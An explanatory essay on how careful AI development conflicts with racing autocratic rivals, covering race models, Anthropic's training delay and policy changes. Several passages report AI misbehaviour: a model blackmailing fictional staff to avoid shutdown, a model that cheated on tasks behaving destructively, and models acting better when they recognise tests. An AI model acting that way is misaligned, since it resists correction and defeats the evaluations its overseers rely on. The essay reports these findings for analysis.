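# Why careful AI development conflicts with staying ahead of autocratic rivals

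## What is the tension between careful AI development and staying ahead of autocracies?

Building advanced AI safely takes time, and many people in democratic countries fear that an authoritarian state, in practice China, would use that time to overtake them. Democracies may build systems they cannot control if they hurry, but if they hold back, the first country to have advanced AI may be one that uses it to repress its own people and threaten others.

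The best-known statement of the problem comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers of AI one at a time. Near the end, in a section headed "Humanity's test", he says that measures against one danger can make another worse. He says that taking time to develop AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. Tools for fighting autocrats and terrorists threaten liberty at home. Economic disruption may also leave the public too angry for the calm policy that the other problems need.

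### The systems, the companies and the rival

Amodei worries more about what he calls powerful AI than about today's chatbots. He means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. In his definition, the hardware that trained the model could also run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state that had one when its rivals did not would gain in weapons design, hacking and strategy at once.

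He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%. The date matters because if powerful AI were thirty years off, a country that spent six extra months on testing would have decades to make up the delay.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They train a model on huge amounts of text and many kinds of task rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so the result can differ from what they wanted. Misalignment is the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. When Anthropic told Claude in a laboratory test that it would be shut down, the model sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown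 button, and Amodei reports that other companies' models often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial because the set-up strongly encourages the bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar situations that nobody has noticed. He cites an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments, where a model that had cheated on its tasks went on to behave destructively in other ways.

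A powerful, badly misaligned AI system could cause a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop it. Amodei thinks this risk is credible enough to justify significant sacrifices, though he does not think theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable.

Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party more than any other actor. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. Some other autocracies have large data centres, but most have no company at the frontier. He also fears that a lead could grow, because if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the first country to start that loop may pull away. This is why people in this debate often measure a lead in months, meaning the time a follower would need to match the leader's current capabilities.

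Much of the argument depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it, though Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence. Compute also comes from physical goods, which a government can withhold. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. That view leads directly to export controls, which are government limits on selling those goods abroad.

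### How reducing one danger can increase another

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes CEO Dario Amodei's judgement that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay lowered risk but gave every competitor time to gain ground. However, Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its American competitors. A company can fall behind other US firms without the United States losing its lead over China, and people on all sides of this debate tend to confuse the two races.

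Amodei uses the recording of public conversations to illustrate the tension between security and liberty. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation, even those on street corners, without violating the Constitution. Until now, nobody could have sorted through so many conversations, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. If a government built such a system to catch a group planning to release a virus, the attack would become less likely, but whoever next held office could use the system to list their opponents.

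Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This excludes mass propaganda and domestic mass surveillance (collecting information on a whole population rather than on named suspects). He admits that the rule is unclear on fully autonomous weapons and AI advice about strategy, because a democracy under attack would have good reasons to want both.

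The economic conflict differs from the trade-off between time and safety, because lost jobs would make it harder for a democracy to deal with everything else. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a faster race with China would bring that shock on sooner. Angry voters might then demand a ban on new data centres, which would reduce the compute that the lead depends on. Amodei lists such a ban among the proposals that miss the real concerns. Some voters are already angry, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the view that voters in the US midterm elections were "unhappy about AI". The backlash could also help, since Amodei calls it a possible corrective and says it gives him hope for a consensus on dealing with the risks.

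### The plan to spend a lead

Amodei proposes to resolve the conflict between care and speed by lengthening the democracies' lead over China and using part of it to build more carefully. Democracies would deny China chips and chip-making machines, which would slow its progress for a few years. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that with a two-year lead, the United States might devote six months to safety and still be eighteen months ahead. The plan fails if the lead is shorter than the time safety requires, or if companies within the democracies use up the lead competing with one another, so he wants a common legal framework for them as well.

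He is less convincing on why nothing stronger would work. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on regardless. He based this on how much there is to gain from the technology and the lack of any means of enforcement, without drawing on any record of what Beijing has accepted or refused. He made an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of joint restraint because dictatorships do not want bioterrorism either. He has since changed his position, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for slower progress, though still not for a pause.

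Amodei has a financial interest in this debate. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and each of its seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway helps justify its business. The company also has financial reasons to be less careful. Legal experts told NPR that shareholders' demands may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. A trust that appoints four of the seven directors is meant to protect the company's mission, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. In a message printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*,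 Amodei promised at the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, but investors have had little time to test that promise.

### What careful development consists of

Careful AI development requires tasks that each use staff, money, computing power or time that a developer could have put into a stronger model.

Before releasing a new model, developers test it for dangerous skills and bad behaviour. Anthropic publishes its findings in system cards, which often run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei says these take substantial effort that the company could have spent on commercial advantage. Testing has also become harder as models have improved. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it no longer recognised it was being evaluated, its behaviour got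 worse. A clean test result may therefore only mean that a model behaves well under observation, so a careful developer has to look for other evidence, which takes longer.

Alignment research tries to make models pursue what their developers intend. One method is training, as when Anthropic trains Claude on a written statement of values that it calls a constitution. Another is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, which might expose a fault that no test has triggered. This research needs the same skilled people who make models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work within a few months, and is moving more than 100 others.

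Safeguards deal with misuse of the finished model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output that would help someone make a biological weapon. In some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of inference (the computing needed to answer users), an expense that continues for as long as the model is in service. Safeguards also include protection against theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the leader's work without doing it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

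The simplest way to be careful with AI is to delay releasing it. Anthropic had a first version of Claude just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure whether such a new technology was safe and did not want to start a race. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had "real commercial consequences" and also set the company's culture. The delay did not prevent a race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

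Some safety work also benefits the company that does it. A model that reliably does what its users want is a better product, and Amodei grants that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits. Safety work conflicts most with speed when no customer would pay for it, and nobody knows how much of that work would be enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's belief that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He may be right, but he doesn't present this as a measured result.

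### The main positions

Amodei wants to keep the American lead over China and use part of it for safety. Others want to win as fast as possible, and argue that any rule that slows American companies lets China jump ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct", and he proposes export controls to address it.

Some people want companies or states to agree to stop or slow AI, because they think anyone who won the race recklessly would lose along with everyone else. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from this side, although he thought an earlier open letter calling for a pause was a mistake. He objects that Amodei commits himself to racing and does not even discuss building the capacity to slow down if necessary.

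Others argue that the AI race is not real, and that talking about one helps to create it. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He supports export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes.

Finally, some people see power at home as the greater danger, because a government or company with powerful AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can now refuse it. Amodei takes this seriously enough to rank democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears. He ranks AI companies fourth, which Mowshowitz calls "curious", adding that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations is presumably the United States. The US government has already used security powers on an American AI company. In mid-2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the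 Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define.

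## Why does a race reward taking less care?

A developer that delays a model, as Anthropic did, bears the whole competitive loss itself. If the extra work prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including the competitors that did not wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders.

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this pressure. The models are useful because building one requires stating what has to be true for caution to lose, and some of those assumptions are easy to dispute. They cannot show how real companies behave.

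### The safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the classic model, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can still win by cutting its precautions. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

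A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower may undercut it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it an AI worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

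s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition. That level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 with the same lead. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it cuts safety to win or stays behind, so the leader cannot add more safety without losing the race. Halving enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead. The enmity here is the follower's, so how careful a leading democracy can be depends on how bad its autocratic rival thinks a democratic victory would be.

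To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. They also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
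| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

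More surprisingly, the teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because no team can discover that the race is close. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous case, although at low µ and low enmity it can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to race, not to learn that the rival has slowed down. The model is therefore not a case for secrecy in AI development, which the paper warns can get in the way of trust and agreements.

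### When racing is worth the risk

A made-up example shows how much the choice between being careful and racing depends on the value a country or company puts on its rival's victory. Suppose that being careful carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 40% chance of winning. Racing raises the risk to 20% and the chance of winning to 60%. Winning is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a rival's win v.

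- Care is worth 0.95 × (0.4 + 0.6v), or 0.38 + 0.57v.
- Racing is worth 0.80 × (0.6 + 0.4v), or 0.48 + 0.32v.

Racing is better only when v, the value of a rival's win on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (winning), is below 0.4. Someone who thinks a rival's win would be no better than a catastrophe should race, because racing is then worth 0.48 and care 0.38. If they think it would be 80% as good as winning, care is the better choice, at about 0.84 compared with about 0.74 for racing.

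The break-even value of v falls quickly as racing becomes riskier. If racing carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile for any v below about 0.76. At a 30% risk, v would have to be below about 0.14. Above a risk of about 37%, racing is never worthwhile, even for someone who considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree about how bad Chinese dominance would be and still disagree about racing, because one thinks the technology is more dangerous.

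This calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed. In a real race the rival faces the same choice, and its decision may depend on what it expects the first side to do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other side does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Each cell in the illustrative table below lists side A's payoff first and side B's second.

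| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 12 instead of 10 if B is careful, and 1 instead of nothing if B races. A promise from B to be careful would not help, because A would take advantage of it by racing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, is instead a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to be careful if the other is, and races only if it expects the other to race.

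| Trust dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, corrected by swapping two numbers. When the two sides choose differently, their table gives 2 to the careful side and 0 to the racing side. That would make care the best choice in every case, which contradicts their definition.

The two tables differ only in what a side gains by racing past a careful rival. A shared risk of losing control reduces that gain, because the winner would suffer too. Suppose racing past a careful rival has a probability p of ending in loss of control, which leaves both sides with nothing. The payoff of 12 in the first table becomes 12 × (1 − p), which is less than 10 once p is above about 17%. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, because racing is better than being careful only if the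 rival also races and the race between them has some chance of ending well.

The main argument for racing is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider what else would follow if this were true. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, though Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is. To gain a decisive advantage, a country would also have to progress too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. They add that rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and that a successful project could give a few people enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

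This is a good reply to someone who believes superintelligence would be both all-powerful and easy to control. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because both the prize and the danger are then smaller. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit and apply their argument only to superintelligence, so it does not rule out the United States seeking a general technological lead.

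A shared danger does not necessarily stop a race. In one example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, but would hold back if it put China's chance of building it below 10%.

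The less each side gains from mutual care, the more it needs to trust the other. With the payoffs in the second table, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that B will be careful too. If mutual care were worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. They are right that this would still be a trust dilemma, but it would be a much more fragile one.

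*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that past arms races carried the dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war, and that an AI race adds the danger of losing control of the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

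All of these arguments depend on governments recognising the danger. If Washington puts the risk of losing control at 30% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Washington may be in a trust dilemma while Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma. Washington then can't rely on self-interest to make Beijing careful, however well each side understands its own position.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Real rivals can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and this risk does not fall as the gap widens. Pacing means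 advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk of racing as an equivalent constant rate and compare it with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. This cutoff is the extra profit growth they get if both race instead of both pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both companies is no longer stable, because either would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.
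- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company prefers that both slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which one company starts slightly ahead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the leader expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down too. With faster safety research (g = 0.9), the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies will pace themselves at much lower levels of risk.

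In the lowest range of risk, the companies earn more when both race than when both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The model includes only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so a risk acceptable to them could be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of the harm to others into account.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the results are a poor basis for reassuring people who worry about China. When one company is ahead, pacing works because the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and the two then advance together. That may be tolerable for two American companies, but a democracy trying to stay ahead of an autocracy would have to give up its lead. The leader also never slows down if safety has fallen too far behind,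 because it would lose too much by waiting.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, it can build a lead before the other responds. In the middle range of risk, the companies can then sustain a joint slowdown only if the delay between progress and release is short enough. With longer delays, both would still prefer to slow down together, but each would gain by cheating, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

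The same two economists had already studied companies that can stop only once and for good. In that earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, it takes time for a company to notice that its rival has stopped. If this takes too long, both companies may carry on forever, which makes disaster certain. The outcome also depends on whether each believes that the other is rational enough to stop. When that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone.)

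More transparency is not always better. Faster detection reduces the disadvantage of waiting for the rival to stop first, so a modest improvement can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early. A larger improvement restores it. Armstrong and colleagues found a different information problem, in which knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to take risks. Publishing a company's capabilities may speed up the race, while letting others verify that the company has slowed down may ease it.

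### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Companies have two reasons to move too fast. A company bears only part of the harm its speed may cause, and it wants to take the market from its rivals. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

His model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning it.

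| Situation in Gan's model | Months from start to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. A reader who thinks 75% is far too high can set aside the exact percentages and look at how the companies' incentives work.

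In the model, a company under a common rule accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risk rates, which is not quite the same as a probability. A racing company requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from its preference for earlier profits, 0.5 from ignoring the harm it does to the others, and 7.5 from the chance to win the prize.

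Gan's model makes the prize look overwhelmingly important partly because of how he set it up. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research, and he acknowledges that this target largely determines the prize's share of the incentive. That share also depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If he first makes each company count all the harm from its own research, the contest accounts for only about 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so it makes little sense to assign a true share to either.

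Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion without calibrating a model to a particular forecast. In one of their examples, two companies that split the market equally, regardless of whose technology is better, stop developing by the time the disaster rate reaches 0.3. If the company with better technology gets a larger share, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

In Gan's model, slowing down makes AI safer only because safety research continues during the delay and makes every later stage less dangerous. Without that learning, a slower pace would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer. Companies would not choose it, and a common rule would not require it. Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to explain what people will learn in the extra time.

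Rules that require more safety work can also lose some of their effect if companies respond by doing more capability research. When Gan makes every company use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the companies also increase the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%.

He finds that if all companies published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. His model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the research. A measure that slows the race between American companies could therefore shorten the American lead over China.

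Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their analysis, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom. Once the market passes a critical size, the companies race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

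Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead companies to release AI too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' mistakes. Premature release becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more similar. In most race models, whoever moves first gets the whole advantage, so companies have no reason to wait and learn.

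### An experiment with people

Few researchers have tested whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had them repeatedly choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

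The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, and tied players shared it. But each Unsafe choice raised a winner's risk of a setback. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models in place of people, a player who had a setback lost the prize and everything earned along the way.

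The experiment did not confirm the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (a regression coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (−0.296, p = 0.048).

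The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes, is the weaker of the two results. It is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the researchers leave out each player's first-round choice. It also depends on the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

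The experiment also leaves out an unusual danger of the AI race, that one competitor's recklessness might destroy everyone. Each player's risk was private, so a reckless player could lose everything without hurting a careful opponent. The results therefore provide some evidence about the fear of falling behind, but none about whether people hold back when the danger is shared.

### What the models leave out

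Most of these models treat the participants as identical and equally hostile to one another. An American developer may feel very differently about losing to another American company than about losing to a Chinese one. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues shows roughly why this matters. Suppose a leader has a domestic rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival would allow a safety level of 0.5, but the foreign one allows only 0.3. The foreign rival sets the limit, even though it is further behind, because it has more to fear from losing. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's earlier call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI gives China and Russia reason to feel threatened. If they do feel threatened, talk of winning could reduce how much caution a lead allows.

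The race models also usually assume that companies keep their discoveries to themselves until they choose to share them. In practice, a follower can steal the leader's model weights or train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). A leader that races ahead may therefore help its rival advance too, which would make speed less valuable than the race models suggest.

Nobody knows how the danger changes as AI advances, although everyone does in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh. In the break-even example, changing the estimated risk of racing from 20% to 30% can reverse the decision. Companies and governments also have reasons to prefer the estimate that lets them do what they already want.

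The best outcome for the companies in these models may not be the best one for the public. Gan leaves out both the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. Counting that harm would favour going more slowly, but counting the benefits that people would have to wait for, such as medicines, would favour going faster.

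## Has competition made AI developers and governments less careful?

If the race models are right, companies with close rivals should take less care. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, give this some support, because both companies make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. But in the summer of 2026 both stopped valuable work after their AI models broke into other organisations' computers, which we would not expect in a simple race to the bottom.

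### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. It consisted mostly of conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards around it.

Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. The table compares the 2025 text with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

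| Situation | What Anthropic promised in May 2025 | What it promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards are too weak for a new model | Find temporary safeguards that protect as well, or withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is strong enough | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic recommends the strongest safeguards to the whole industry, but does not commit to them alone |
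| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead is significant |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic's are at least as good |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The rule for a clear lead resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

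Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause is the one race models would predict. It wrote that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

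Anthropic's old safety promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how its exception for rivals grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds the strongest measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

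Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. Its tests could no longer rule out that a model could help make biological weapons, but they did not show that the model was dangerous either. That made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic also cited a RAND report that called the strictest security standard, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have had the same problems, but it could have waited for better tests and security.

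The timing is somewhat suspicious. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The old policy would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels if a model had that ability. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a much higher one. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic was already publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage its work.

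Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the old rules gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

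### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system, meaning one with "High" or "Critical" capability that lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

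The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but they restrict OpenAI least when its rival is most reckless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and an equally capable rival's stop only 60%. People who want a weapon will use the rival's model. OpenAI could then let its safeguards weaken until they stopped only 70% of attempts without adding much to the overall danger, and it would still be more protective than the rival. If every developer reasoned this way, the safeguards of the least careful one would determine how far the others could weaken theirs.

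A less noticed part of the framework covers routine decisions. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether the safeguards on a high-risk model are good enough, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the conditions above applies to these judgements. OpenAI has to announce a formal adjustment, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell how far a rival's conduct had influenced an ordinary release.

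A clause that lets OpenAI take less care does not prove that it did so. Shorter testing would be more direct evidence, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews may not mean less care, though, because a company can also shorten them by automating them.

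### Cheap safeguards have lasted

The classifiers that block help with biological weapons are a good test of the theory. Amodei says they account for close to 5% of inference costs for some models, so a company that spent $1 billion a year on inference for such models could save nearly $50 million by switching them off. Most customers would not notice, and the harm from an attack would fall mainly on other people. A company under pressure to cut its prices therefore always has a reason to remove the classifiers.

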